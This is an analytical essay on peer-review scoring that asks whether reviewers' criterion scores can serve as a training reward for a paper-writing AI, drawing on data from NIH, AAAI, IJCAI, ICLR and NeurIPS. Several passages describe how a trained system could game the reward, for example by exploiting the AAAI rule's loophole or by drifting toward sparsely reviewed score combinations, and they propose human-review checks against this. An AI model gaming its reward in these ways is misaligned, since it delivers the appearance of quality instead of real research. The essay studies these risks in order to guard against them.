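A consistent rule for combining criterion scores doesn't correct errors in the scores themselves. The clearest evidence comes from *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether reviewers combined the criterion scores in a way that disadvantaged Black applicants. The study examined applications from 2014 to 2016 for R01 grants, NIH's main grant for projects that researchers propose themselves. NIH funded 10.2% of applications from Black lead researchers and 18.5% of those from white ones.

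About three reviewers scored each application on significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment, from 1 (best) to 9, and gave a preliminary overall score. Erosheva and colleagues matched 890 applications from Black researchers with 1,676 from white researchers on eight characteristics, including career stage, area of science and how much NIH money the applicant's institution received. They then estimated the racial gap in the overall score and how it changed as they controlled for more variables.

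| Controls, in addition to the structure of the review panels | Gap in overall score (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.466 |
| Characteristics of applicant and application | 0.350 |
| Criterion scores | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.014 |

A gap of 0.3 points can affect funding near the cutoff, and this one almost vanished once the researchers controlled for criterion scores. Reviewers gave approach slightly more weight for Black applicants, with each point moving the overall score by 0.04 points more, but differences in weighting rarely changed the expected overall score by as much as 0.1. Black applicants received worse average scores on all five criteria. The largest difference was on approach, where they averaged 4.75 and a random sample of white applicants averaged 4.12. Approach also had the most weight, with each point moving the overall score by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.13 for innovation.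 These figures imply that approach alone accounted for roughly 0.38 of the 0.70-point gap in overall score between Black applicants and the random sample. The weights for approach and innovation are close to the 0.67 and 0.14 from the older NIH analysis.

So the disparity was in the criterion scores, and any reward that combined those scores would have inherited it. Some or all of it may be bias, but we can't determine how much from the study. Erosheva and colleagues list other possible causes, including research topics that reviewers consider less important and unequal mentoring and professional networks over a career. Experiments on the effect of knowing an applicant's race have had mixed results. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) describes one experiment in which removing applicants' identities halved the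 racial gap in overall scores, and another in which changing the names on otherwise identical proposals made little or no difference.

The order in which reviewers settle their scores also matters. If reviewers choose criterion scores to fit an overall impression, controlling for those scores would make the racial gap disappear even if prejudice had shaped that impression. Nobody knows how reviewers proceed, so Prakash and colleagues include this backward order as one of two extreme possibilities. There is some evidence that reviewers don't always update the two kinds of score together. Erosheva and colleagues found that only 43% of reviewers who changed their overall scores after a panel discussion recorded matching changes in their criterion scores, although NIH asks for them.

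In January 2025, NIH changed its review form, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. Reviewers now give one score for importance and one for rigour and feasibility, and judge the applicants' expertise and resources only as appropriate or as having gaps. Prakash and colleagues used scores from the old form to estimate how the change to a yes-or-no judgement would affect selection for panel discussion. In their data, 56.4% of white applicants and 43.9% of Black applicants had qualified for discussion. The gap stayed about the same under both assumptions about the order of scoring, but equalizing the overall scores removed nearly all of it. These estimates depend on causal assumptions that the data can't verify and on reviewers behaving much as they did under the old form, but they give little reason to expect that rearranging the criteria will remove a disparity that reviewers express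 through their scores.

### Noise and tilt

*The consistency of peer-reviewers* (Bolek, Marolov and colleagues, 2022) compared reviewers' scores for separate parts of manuscripts with their recommendations to editors. The scores didn't fully reflect the recommendations, and even the total score left the recommendation slightly unpredictable. Scores for the main text and the conclusions correlated most closely with it. Because the scores cover sections of a paper, they can't show how reviewers weigh soundness against clarity. In a short comment on the study later that year, Dunleavy linked consistency to commensuration. If differences in weighting explain the mismatch, it need not be a sign of carelessness, since two reviewers can agree on every part of a paper and still disagree about the whole.

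Differences of this kind harm a reward in one way, and a weighting that reviewers share harms it in another. Let reviewer r give criterion j the weight w_rj, so that the overall score is

y_r = Σⱼ w_rj xⱼ, with w_rj = w̄ⱼ + δ_rj.

Here w̄ⱼ is the average weight among reviewers and δ_rj is this reviewer's departure from it. The departures average to zero across reviewers, so their effect on the mean score of n independent reviewers shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is noise. Now let w*ⱼ be the weights that the developer wants. The average weights push the score away from the developer's target by

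Σⱼ (w̄ⱼ − w*ⱼ) xⱼ,

and n does not appear in this expression. This is tilt, and collecting more reviews does not reduce it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer wants soundness to count for 0.7 and presentation for 0.3, while reviewers on average give each 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between reviewers. One paper scores 4 for soundness and 2 for presentation, and another scores 2 and 4. By the developer's weights, the sounder paper should lead by 0.8 points. With four reviewers, its measured lead averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, so either paper may come out ahead. With 400 reviewers, the standard deviation falls to 0.04, but the average lead is still zero, so adding reviewers does not recover the 0.8-point difference.

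In the NIH data, reviews with the same criterion scores still differ in their overall scores. Erosheva and colleagues' estimates of this variation include a standard deviation of 0.29 points from some reviewers being generally harsher or more lenient than others, and 0.56 from everything left over. For the average of three reviewers, these combine to about 0.36 points, more than the 0.3 that the researchers considered enough to affect funding. Some of this variation comes from reviewers weighting the criteria differently, but some must come from rounding to whole numbers and from considerations that the five criteria leave out.

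Noise in review scores mainly makes training slower and more expensive. If the errors are independent of what the system does, they don't favour any particular kind of paper, and a reward model fitted to thousands of reviews averages much of the noise away. But the model also learns the reviewers' bias in how they weigh the criteria, and more data only makes it reproduce that bias more exactly. A system trained on that reward then moves steadily towards whatever the reviewers overweight, much as authors learned to withhold null results.

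Tilt and noise do not correspond exactly to the forms of bias that Heesen distinguishes. Overweighting one criterion for every paper is a tilt. Giving different overall scores to papers with the same criterion scores is noise if it happens at random, but if reviewers regularly favour famous authors or fluent prose in this way, the errors are all in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them.

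Replacing many human reviewers with a single AI model can also turn random error into systematic bias. One human reviewer's unusual weighting of the criteria affects a few papers and tends to cancel out against the quirks of other reviewers, but an AI reviewer that scores every draft with that weighting shifts them all in the same direction.

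## Replacing each reviewer's weights with one shared mapping

A conference can set its own weighting of the criteria and ask reviewers to apply it. AAAI tried this in 2013, and many of its reviewers ignored the instructions. Researchers have since proposed using the reviews to learn one mapping from criterion scores to an overall recommendation, then replacing each reviewer's recommendation with the mapping's output. A developer can use the same mapping to turn criterion scores into a reward.

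### The mapping that AAAI wrote by hand

According to the preface to the AAAI (2013) proceedings, the program chairs wanted to publish more innovative work without sacrificing technical quality. Four committee members judged each paper on eight criteria: technical quality, experimental analysis, formal analysis, clarity, novelty of the question, novelty of the solution, breadth of interest and potential impact. The chairs looked hardest at papers that scored very high on one criterion and very low on another, hoping to find "diamonds in the rough". They did not average the eight scores.

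Reviewers scored each criterion from 1 to 6 and had detailed instructions for turning the scores into a recommendation. Noothigattu and colleagues quote the rule for a strong accept: "a 5 or 6 in some category, no 1 in any category". A paper with 5 for clarity and 2 for everything else met this rule, while a paper with 4 on all eight criteria did not.

Noothigattu and colleagues blame the failure on the difficulty of the task. Eight criteria with six levels each give 1,679,616 combinations, and the chairs had to choose a recommendation for every one. A short rule covers them all, including many that its writers never considered. Of the 390,625 combinations without a 1, the AAAI rule gives a strong accept to 384,064, or 98%. Real scores don't spread evenly over the combinations, so the share of actual papers was surely lower, but a reviewer who followed the rule would still have had to recommend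 some papers she thought dull.

A developer doesn't have to worry about reviewers ignoring a rule, because a program can apply any rule to every paper. The loophole is a bigger problem, because a human reviewer can notice that a rule gives an absurd result and disregard it, whereas training would push a system towards that result. Under the AAAI rule, a system could earn the top recommendation by raising clarity to 5 and keeping everything else at 2.

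### Learning the mapping from reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues assume that each reviewer has some monotone function in mind. They fit one function to everybody's reviews because estimating each reviewer's function separately would take far more reviews than anyone writes. Five criteria with ten levels each allow 100,000 combinations, but at IJCAI 2017, 238 of the 1,725 reviewers in the data reviewed a single paper and only seven reviewed nine or more.

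Let xᵢₐ be the criterion scores that reviewer i gave paper a, and yᵢₐ her overall recommendation. Among all monotone functions f, the method picks the one that minimizes

{ Σᵢ [ Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

The inner sum runs over the papers that reviewer i reviewed and combines the gaps between her recommendations and those of the candidate function into one number. The exponent p controls how the gaps combine. With p = 1 they add up, and as p grows the largest gap has more influence. The outer sum combines the reviewers' numbers in the same way, with q in place of p, so a large q gives the most influence to the reviewer whom the function fits worst. The result is called the L(p,q) loss. If several functions tie for the lowest loss, the method takes the one whose outputs have the smallest sum of squares.

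The conference then applies the chosen f to every review. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 3 for soundness, 2 for presentation and 4 for contribution, with an overall rating of 4. If f returns 6 for those three scores, the conference records 6 as the overall rating. It keeps her criterion scores and replaces only her way of combining them.

### Why the loss has to be a sum of absolute gaps

Different values of p and q give different functions, and nobody has a list of correct recommendations against which to compare them. Noothigattu and colleagues borrow a method from social choice theory. They describe a simple situation in which it is clear how a good method should behave, and ask which values of p and q behave that way. In this situation every reviewer reviews every paper and all reviewers agree on the criterion scores, so they disagree only about how to combine them. The researchers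 impose three conditions:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f gives it that recommendation too.
- Efficiency: sort the recommendations for papers a and b from lowest to highest. If each of a's is at least as high as the one in the same position for b, then f rates a at least as high as b.
- Strategyproofness: a reviewer cannot bring the ratings from f closer to her true opinions by reporting false ones.

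They prove that L(p,q) meets all three conditions only when p = q = 1.

With p = q = 1, the loss is the sum of all the absolute gaps, and in this situation it splits into a separate sum for each paper. Suppose a paper has recommendations of 3, 5 and 8. If f gives it 6, lowering that to 5 brings f one point closer to two of the recommendations and one point further from the third, so the sum falls. The sum is smallest at 5, where as many recommendations are above as below. The best value for each paper is therefore the median (the lower of the two middle values when the number of reviewers is even). The medians are also monotone, because if paper a scores at least as high as paper b on every criterion, each reviewer recommends a at least as strongly, so a's median is at least as high as b's.

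Using the median also means that reviewers gain nothing by lying. The reviewer who gave 8 would like a higher result, but reporting 10 leaves the median at 5, and reporting anything below 5 lowers it. If the method used the mean, reporting 10 would raise the result from 5.3 to 6.

Any q above 1 fails in this way. With one paper and two reviewers who give it 1 and 0, such a loss returns 0.5. If the more favourable reviewer reports 2 instead, it returns 1, the score she wanted. With q = 1 and p infinite, so that only each reviewer's largest gap counts, the method violates consensus. Suppose one reviewer gives two papers 0 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 1. Both rate the second paper 1, but many pairs of ratings have the same minimal loss, and the tie-breaking rule selects 0.5 for each paper.

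The remaining case has q = 1 and p between 1 and infinity. Three reviewers, A, B and C, rate two papers, and each paper scores higher than the other on at least one criterion.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 2 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer C | 0 | 0 |
| Result with L(1,1), the median | 0 | 0 |
| Result with L(2,1) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Result with L(2,2), the mean | 0.67 | 0.33 |

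In ascending order, paper 1's recommendations are 0, 0 and 2, and paper 2's are 0, 0 and 1. Paper 1 should therefore rate at least as high as paper 2, but L(2,1) ranks it lower.

This happens because L(2,1) measures each reviewer's disagreement as a straight-line distance in a plane, with one axis for each paper. The best point is the Fermat point of the triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which has the smallest total distance to the three corners. Each reviewer pulls this point towards her own ratings with the same force, however far away she is. A is far away along the axis for paper 1, so nearly all her force raises paper 1 and only about 0.17 of it lowers paper 2. B is closer, and about 0.34 of her force lowers paper 1. B's zero therefore lowers paper 1 more than A's zero lowers paper 2.

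If A had given paper 1 a 1, the two papers would have tied at 0.21. Raising her score to 2 adds 0.04 to paper 1 and 0.09 to paper 2. As her score for paper 1 grows without limit, paper 1 approaches only 0.29, while paper 2 approaches 0.50. A reward fitted with this loss could therefore rise more for a competing paper than for the paper given the higher score, even though squared and unsquared distances both look like reasonable choices.

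The theorem's three conditions apply where all reviewers agree on x, so strategyproofness covers false overall recommendations but not false criterion scores. A reviewer who wants a paper rejected and knows that the conference will replace her recommendation can lower her soundness score.

### The mapping at IJCAI 2017

Noothigattu and colleagues applied L(1,1) to the 9,197 IJCAI reviews, took the median of f(x) over each paper's reviewers, and selected the top 27.27% of papers, the share the conference had accepted. For each reviewer, they averaged the absolute gap between her recommendations and the mapping's output. Across reviewers, these averages had a mean of 0.470 points on the scale from 1 to 10 and a standard deviation of 0.382.

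The mapping's selection overlapped 79.2% with the papers IJCAI accepted, so it would have replaced about 135 of the 649 accepted papers. Some of those changes are unrelated to weights, because the actual decisions also reflected discussion among reviewers and chairs. The researchers were not trying to reproduce the conference's decisions, and argue that their selection is better because it represents the opinion of the whole community. That is an argument about fairness. The IJCAI data do not show how the papers later fared, so they cannot be used to test whether the selection was better science.

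To test how well the shared mapping works with less data, the researchers drew one review at random for each paper, fitted the mapping to those reviews alone, and selected the top papers again. About 60% of them matched the selection based on all the reviews, compared with the 27% expected by chance. The other 40% differed partly because reviewers still disagree over the criterion scores, and partly because a mapping fitted to fewer reviews is less accurate.

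Noothigattu and colleagues fit the mapping to the same reviews they apply it to, which risks overfitting, or learning noise in the data. They argue that this is acceptable because the mapping summarizes opinions and does not have to predict new ones. That holds for a conference that uses the mapping once, on the reviews that produced it, but not for a reward, which must score papers that no one has reviewed. With 9,197 reviews and 100,000 possible combinations, the IJCAI mapping can fit individual reviewers closely wherever monotonicity allows, so 0.470 probably understates how much reviewers disagree.

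### A penalty for departing from a weighted sum

The method that Kitch and Shah used on the ICLR 2026 reviews deals with new papers directly. It fits a monotone function f and a weighted sum g together, by minimizing

(1/N) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/K) Σₓ (f(x) − g(x))²

The first part of the loss is the average squared gap between f and the overall recommendations in the N reviews. The second is the average squared gap between f and a weighted sum g over the K combinations of criterion scores that occur in the data, multiplied by a penalty λ. With λ = 0, f can take any monotone shape. As λ grows, f moves towards g, and with λ infinite the two are equal. A weighted sum suits small datasets because it has few numbers to estimate, while an unrestricted monotone function is more flexible but needs many more reviews.

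The researchers choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the function to three quarters of the reviews with each of 20 values of λ, from zero to infinity, and measure the squared error on the remaining quarter. They keep the λ with the lowest error and fit the function again to all the reviews. In simulations with two criteria, where the lowest weighted score alone determined the overall score, a pure weighted sum had about 1.2 times the error of their method with 50 reviews and over 13 times with 1,000. More data could not fix the weighted sum's error because a weighted sum cannot represent that rule.

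The chosen λ varied with the amount of data. Cross-validation gave an infinite penalty for 89 evaluations of robotics designs by experts in two fields, and a penalty of zero for the ICLR reviews of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The ICLR 2026 mapping is therefore an ordinary least-squares fit under the monotonicity condition. In the terms of Noothigattu and colleagues, it uses L(2,2), which takes averages instead of the medians used by L(1,1), so it is not strategyproof.

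Kitch and Shah argue that people who mainly need accurate estimates may not need the axioms. This is probably true for a reward based on ICLR reviews. The 64 combinations have almost 1,200 reviews each on average, so one reviewer who moves her rating by 2 points typically shifts a combination's mean by about 0.002. A mapping made of means can also register smaller gains than a median mapping, which at ICLR would return only the six ratings on the form. With medians, many one-point improvements on a criterion would leave f unchanged, and a system would earn no reward until it improved enough to reach the next rating.

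### How far reviewers are from the shared mapping

Kitch and Shah define the commensuration bias of each ICLR 2026 review as |f(x) − y|, the distance between the reviewer's rating and the rating the mapping returns for that reviewer's criterion scores. The median is about 0.8 points and the mean 0.9, or slightly under half a rating level. The distance exceeds 3 points in one review in a hundred and 4 points in one in a thousand.

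A third measurement comes from *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), which mainly studied whether people can judge the quality of reviews. For comparison, it fitted an L(1,1) mapping to 33,371 paper reviews from the 2022 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The mean gap was 0.402 with ratings converted to a seven-point scale, or about 0.60 on the original ten-point scale.

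| Conference | Reviews | Overall scale | Loss used in the fit | Mean gap in points | Mean gap in rating levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2017 | 9,197 | 1 to 10 | Absolute | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 33,371 | 1 to 10 | Absolute | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ICLR 2026 | 75,859 | 0 to 10, in steps of 2 | Squared | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The three conferences are close when measured in rating levels, but the table can't support a finer ranking. The IJCAI figure averages over reviewers while the others average over reviews, the review forms differ, and a squared-error fit does not minimize the absolute gap.

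All three figures also include the effects of rounding, which isn't bias. Suppose ICLR reviewers agree perfectly with the mapping but must choose one of the ratings on the form. When f(x) is 5, they have to choose 4 or 6, and either choice counts as a bias of 1 point. If the values of f(x) were spread evenly between the levels, rounding alone would produce a median gap of 0.5 points, a large part of the 0.8 that Kitch and Shah found. The criterion scores are rounded as well. One reviewer's 3 for soundness may mean "almost excellent" and another's "barely good", and if the overall ratings reflect that difference, it counts as inconsistency under the mapping.

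To see how the gaps affect decisions, Kitch and Shah compared two simplified versions of ICLR 2026. One accepts the 29% of papers with the highest mean ratings, and the other accepts the same number with the highest mean f(x). Decisions differ for nearly 16% of papers, or about 3,000 of the 18,789 that received a decision. Because both versions accept the same number, switching from one to the other would replace about 1,500 accepted papers, more than a quarter of the list.

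A change of 0.9 points in the average review can do this because so many papers are near the cutoff. Part of the 16% may come from ties. With four reviewers and ratings in steps of 2, a paper's mean rating is a multiple of 0.5, so many papers have the same mean as the last one accepted. The mapping's finer scores break these ties, which changes decisions without correcting any reviewer's weights.

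Kitch and Shah also note that area chairs make the actual decisions and that a reviewer may have a valid reason to depart from the mapping. They estimate how many decisions depend on the difference between f(x) and y, whatever its cause. Their estimate doesn't show that decisions based on f(x) would be better.

Conferences have mostly used the mapping to find unusual reviews, without replacing ratings. For its 2023 conference, AAAI used an algorithm to identify reviews whose scores implied a very different mapping from the rest, and alerted the senior committee members responsible. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress reports a similar use of the L(1,1) method, in which the organizers notified the equivalents of associate editors. The method found many inconsistencies, the largest a difference of 7. An editor who receives such an alert can read the review and decide whether the reviewer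 had a good reason.

### Using the shared mapping as a reward

Using f(x) as the reward removes one source of luck from selection. Suppose a system writes sixteen drafts that deserve the same criterion scores, and a different person reviews each. The overall ratings will still scatter around the mapping, by about 1.1 points at ICLR. If the scatter is roughly normal, the highest-rated draft will be about 2 points above the average, a full rating level, although no draft is better than another. Rewarding y would train the system on that draft's accidental features. With f(x), all sixteen would tie if the reviewers gave them the same criterion scores.

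Reviewers also disagree on the criterion scores, and f passes on both that disagreement and any systematic errors. An undeserved extra point for soundness raises the result about three times as much when the paper's other scores are high as when they are low. A mapping like f would have left NIH's racial gap almost unchanged because, as Erosheva and colleagues found, the gap was already in the criterion scores. It also doesn't help if reviewers choose an overall rating first and then fill in criterion scores to match.

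The mapping also keeps any weighting that reviewers share, including the kind that Lee thinks harmful to science. If every reviewer gives a beautifully written paper with weak evidence an 8, the consensus condition requires the mapping to return an 8. The median can give a dissenting minority even less influence than the mean does. Suppose three of five reviewers give that paper an 8 and two, who care more about evidence, give it a 2. The median is 8, the same as without those two reviews, while the mean is 5.6.

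A single mapping may not suit the whole community. Theorists and experimenters could reasonably weigh soundness differently, and a mapping fitted mostly to experimenters' reviews would give a system that writes proofs the wrong incentives. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning the groups and a mapping for each, but call an efficient algorithm for this an open problem. The only test of the idea used a different task. Goldberg and colleagues asked authors, reviewers, senior reviewers and outsiders to rate the quality of reviews, and found that separate mappings for the four groups fitted no better than a single one. Because those groups differed in their role at the conference, the result is little evidence about differences between fields.

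Training can also move a system toward combinations of criterion scores for which the mapping rests on few reviews. Kitch and Shah measure accuracy as an average over the criterion scores that reviewers commonly give, so a large error on a rare combination hardly affects it. Poor soundness with excellent presentation and contribution, x = (1, 4, 4), is probably rare among papers by people, who seldom write up a failed experiment well. A system trained for polish could produce it often. If no review in the data had those scores, the method would take the midpoint between the lowest rating of any better combination and the highest rating of any worse one. If those ratings were 7 and 3, it would return 5, even though no reviewer had rated such a paper.

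Requiring the mapping to be monotonic prevents some errors in the reward. If the other scores stay the same, lowering one criterion score can't raise the reward. A reward model trained directly on overall ratings, without this condition, can make such errors wherever it has little training data.

Finally, f(x) discards whatever the form doesn't ask about. A reviewer who suspects that a paper repeats its authors' earlier work under a new title, or who objects to how they obtained their data, may rate it 0 although each criterion score is decent. That objection has no effect on f(x), so training a system on f(x) would not discourage the practice. How much useful judgement is lost this way is unknown, but it could be a lot. On the ICLR 2025 reviews the mapping's squared error was 1.257, and Kitch and Shah estimate that even the best monotone function of the three scores would have left an error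 of about 1.25. They suggest also using the review text in the prediction, which would recover some of the lost reasons but make the mapping harder to inspect.

A developer can leave y out of the reward and still use it as a check, as AAAI used its alerts in 2023. If people review a sample of the system's papers during training, the average of f(x) − y should stay near zero. If f(x) climbs while y does not, the system is raising its criterion scores in ways that reviewers don't value when they judge the whole paper. The check needs human reviewers, because an AI reviewer as consistent as GPT-4o would give a y that mostly repeats f(x). Even with human reviewers, the check misses any trick that raises both numbers together, such as prose that makes weak evidence look sound and the whole paper look better.

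## What a separate soundness score measures

A shared mapping changes how criterion scores combine into an overall rating, but it leaves the scores themselves unchanged. A developer who gives soundness extra weight in a reward assumes that soundness scores contain information about rigour that the other scores lack. If reviewers base all three criterion scores on one overall opinion of the paper, the extra weight achieves nothing. In the available data, reviewers seem to treat soundness as partly separate from the other criteria, but two reviewers of the same paper often disagree about it.

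### Testing for a halo effect

The halo effect, in which a reviewer's general impression of a paper influences every rating, can raise or lower the soundness score. A reviewer who loves the idea may overlook a missing baseline, and one annoyed by sloppy notation may start to doubt the experiments.

The simplest test is to correlate the criterion scores with one another. A common summary is the share of total variance explained by the first common factor, a single quantity constructed to explain as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. In principal component analysis, the simplest version of the method, this share is (1 + 2r)/3 when three criteria all correlate with one another at r. It is 33% for uncorrelated scores, 67% for a correlation of 0.5, and 100% for perfectly correlated scores.

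Careful researchers may also write clearly, so a high share doesn't prove a halo effect. Random error lowers every correlation, so a halo effect can also be present when the share is low. For example, *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results* (2013) reports that in evaluations of research teams, scores on aspects that should have been related correlated only weakly when each team had different experts. The proposed explanation is that each expert has their own habits for turning opinions into ratings, and that these habits may differ between aspects.

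Comparing two reviewers' scores for the same paper avoids much of this, because one reviewer's mood can't affect the other's scores if they work independently. The correlations below are invented.

| Scores compared | Correlation | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and presentation, same reviewer | 0.50 | A real link between the two qualities, plus the reviewer's general impression |
| Soundness and soundness, two reviewers | 0.25 | Anything about soundness that both reviewers notice |
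| Soundness from one reviewer, presentation from another | 0.20 | A real link between the two qualities, plus impressions that both reviewers share |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.20 suggests a strong halo effect within each review. How much soundness differs from presentation also depends on how closely reviewers agree on each score. If two reviewers' presentation scores also correlate at 0.25, the standard correction for random error gives a correlation of 0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.8 between the two criteria. Presentation would then predict 64% (0.8²) of the variation in soundness on which reviewers agree, leaving 36% specific to soundness.

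Anyone who wants to reward rigour and not polish needs the gap between a reviewer's soundness and presentation scores, which is much noisier than either score. With both scores in units of standard deviation, the variance of the gap is 2 × (1 − 0.50) = 1, and the covariance between two reviewers' gaps is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the two gaps correlate at only 0.10.

The comparison misses errors that all reviewers share. If fluent prose makes every reviewer think better of a paper's experiments, for example, all their soundness scores rise and the error looks like agreement. Only studies that alter the writing can detect this.

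### Scores at machine learning conferences

In 2016 the conference now called NeurIPS replaced its single score from 1 to 10 with four scores from 1 to 5, for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. The organizers wanted reviewers to evaluate papers and area chairs to make the decisions. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 13,674 reviews of 2,425 papers. The means in the last column are calculated from the percentages it reports.

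| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 6.7% | 38.3% | 45.0% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 2.59 |
| Novelty | 6.4% | 35.0% | 48.4% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 2.63 |
| Potential impact | 6.6% | 36.4% | 45.9% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 2.62 |
| Clarity | 7.1% | 28.1% | 48.9% | 14.7% | 1.2% | 2.75 |

Reviewers gave slightly higher scores for clarity, and the score distributions for the other three criteria are almost the same. That doesn't show that each paper got the same score on all three, since papers strong on quality but weak on novelty could balance papers with the reverse pattern. The scale probably still encouraged a halo effect, because on every criterion a 3 meant "poster level", a 4 "oral level" and a 5 "award level". To score technical quality, a reviewer had to decide what kind of acceptance the paper deserved, which is close to an overall recommendation. ICLR's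 labels, from poor to excellent, avoid this problem.

The organizers also let reviewers flag a "fatal flaw", and 32% of papers received at least one such flag. After the review period, 2,189 reviewers ranked the papers they had read. Shah and colleagues found 349 cases in which a reviewer ranked a paper they had flagged above one they had not. They suggest that either the reviews were careless or the four criteria were inadequate to express what reviewers thought. By contrast, in only 55 cases did a reviewer score one paper higher than another on all four criteria but rank it lower, so the four scores mostly agreed with reviewers' overall judgement.

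*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) uses larger and more recent data, averaging the criterion scores of ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025 for each outcome.

| Outcome | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.13 |
| Spotlight | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.95 |
| Poster | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.67 |
| Rejected | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.27 |
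| Withdrawn | 2.34 | 2.40 | 2.08 |

The average soundness and presentation scores are within 0.06 points of each other in every row. This looks like a halo effect, but selection could also produce it. When a conference accepts papers with high overall ratings, the accepted papers have higher averages on every criterion that feeds into the rating, even if the criteria are unrelated across submissions.

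The changes reviewers made after reading the authors' replies are more informative. Reviewers raised the overall rating in 10,728 of the ICLR 2025 reviews, and in 72% of those they changed nothing else. In the other 3,021, they changed the soundness score 1,325 times, contribution 1,303 times, presentation 935 times and their stated confidence 717 times, or about 1.4 changes per review. A reviewer who scored every criterion from one general impression would probably have changed several scores together, so this is some evidence that reviewers can treat the criteria separately. It is not conclusive, because a slightly better general impression might raise only one score to the next whole number.

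These figures also suggest that many soundness scores are out of date. Kargaran and colleagues found that replies with evidence-backed clarifications were associated with higher ratings. If new evidence persuaded some of the 10,728 reviewers, most of them did not update their soundness score, which changed in only 12% of the reviews.

Papers written by AI systems are a useful test because their prose may be better than their research. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that produced 166 machine learning papers and a study in which 55 volunteers reviewed 140 of them on a form modelled on ICLR's. Across 282 reviews, presentation averaged 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. The gap of 0.31 between presentation and soundness is much larger than any in the ICLR table, so the reviewers did not simply base the soundness score on presentation, though they may still have given better-written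 papers some undeserved credit for soundness. They also had access to each paper's code and experiment logs, which conference reviewers often lack or don't inspect, and their rubric did not penalize short papers.

In the same reviews, the overall rating correlated at 0.74 with contribution, 0.65 with soundness and 0.45 with presentation. These figures are little help in judging whether the criteria are distinct. If the rating captured everything that the criteria had in common, soundness and contribution would correlate at 0.65 × 0.74, or about 0.48. But the reported figures allow any value from about −0.02 to 0.99 for that correlation. To show whether the criteria are distinct, a study has to report the correlations between them.

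Kang and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between soundness and the overall recommendation at ACL 2017. This seems to count against a strong halo effect, which would have made the correlation clearly positive. But a sample that leaves out most weak papers can hide a halo effect, just as it can hide how much soundness counts toward the recommendation.

### How well reviewers agree

A separate score can still be mostly noise. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 between two reviewers' scores for the same abstract at CCN 2023, a cognitive computational neuroscience conference where 589 reviewers scored 527 abstracts for impact and clarity. Correcting for differences in how harshly reviewers scored and how much of the scale they used raised this to no more than 0.19. The paper also reports that at ICLR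 2023, the correlation between overall ratings rose from 0.24 for reviewers with low confidence to 0.49 for those with the highest, but only 10% of reviewers claimed the highest confidence.

*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) summarizes earlier research in which reviewers in the physical and life sciences rated methods separately from other aspects. The reviewers agreed no better about methods than about significance or interest to readers, even though soundness looks more like a matter of fact than importance does.

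### Venues that separate soundness from importance

Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics ask reviewers for separate soundness and excitement scores. The excitement score lets reviewers record enthusiasm that might otherwise influence the soundness score. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) examined 3,006 reviews from one of these conferences, EMNLP 2025, and found that 29.7% of reviewers changed their overall assessment after the authors replied. That figure doesn't show whether separating soundness from excitement reduced the halo effect, because it concerns only the overall assessment.

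Lu compared first drafts with final versions and found that authors revised their methods and results more than their introductions and conclusions. On a scale where 0 means identical text, the median change was 0.31 for methods and results and 0.13 for introductions and conclusions. A soundness score for the first draft may therefore be wrong for the final paper. Lu also found that many datasets of reviews don't specify which version of the scores they contain. A reward model trained on final papers and early scores would learn to give low scores to experiments that the authors had already fixed.

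PLOS ONE went further and told reviewers to ignore importance altogether. The journal publishes any submission that meets its standards for scientific validity and clear writing and complies with its data policy, however unsurprising the result. Teplitskiy and colleagues obtained the journal's records for 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted in 2011 and 2012. They coded each recommendation from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) and measured agreement between reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.19 in the first round of review.

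They considered this similar to the agreement at conventional journals, citing a review of 48 studies with an average of 0.17. But that average uses a different measure, Cohen's kappa. The review's average intraclass correlation was 0.34, compared with only 0.19 at PLOS ONE. Agreement was therefore typical by one measure and worse than usual by the other. Comparisons across journals are rough because agreement also depends on how much the submissions vary in quality. Still, nothing here suggests that asking only about validity made reviewers more consistent.

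The researchers then tested whether reviewers favoured authors who were close to them professionally. They measured distance in a network of co-authors, with 1 for people who had written a paper together, 2 for co-authors of co-authors, and 3 for everyone further away. They compared reviewers of the same manuscript, which keeps the paper's quality constant. For each step closer to the authors, reviewers scored the manuscript about 0.11 points higher. The researchers' model predicted that reviewers at distance 1 would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time and those at distance 3 or more 20.4% of the time.

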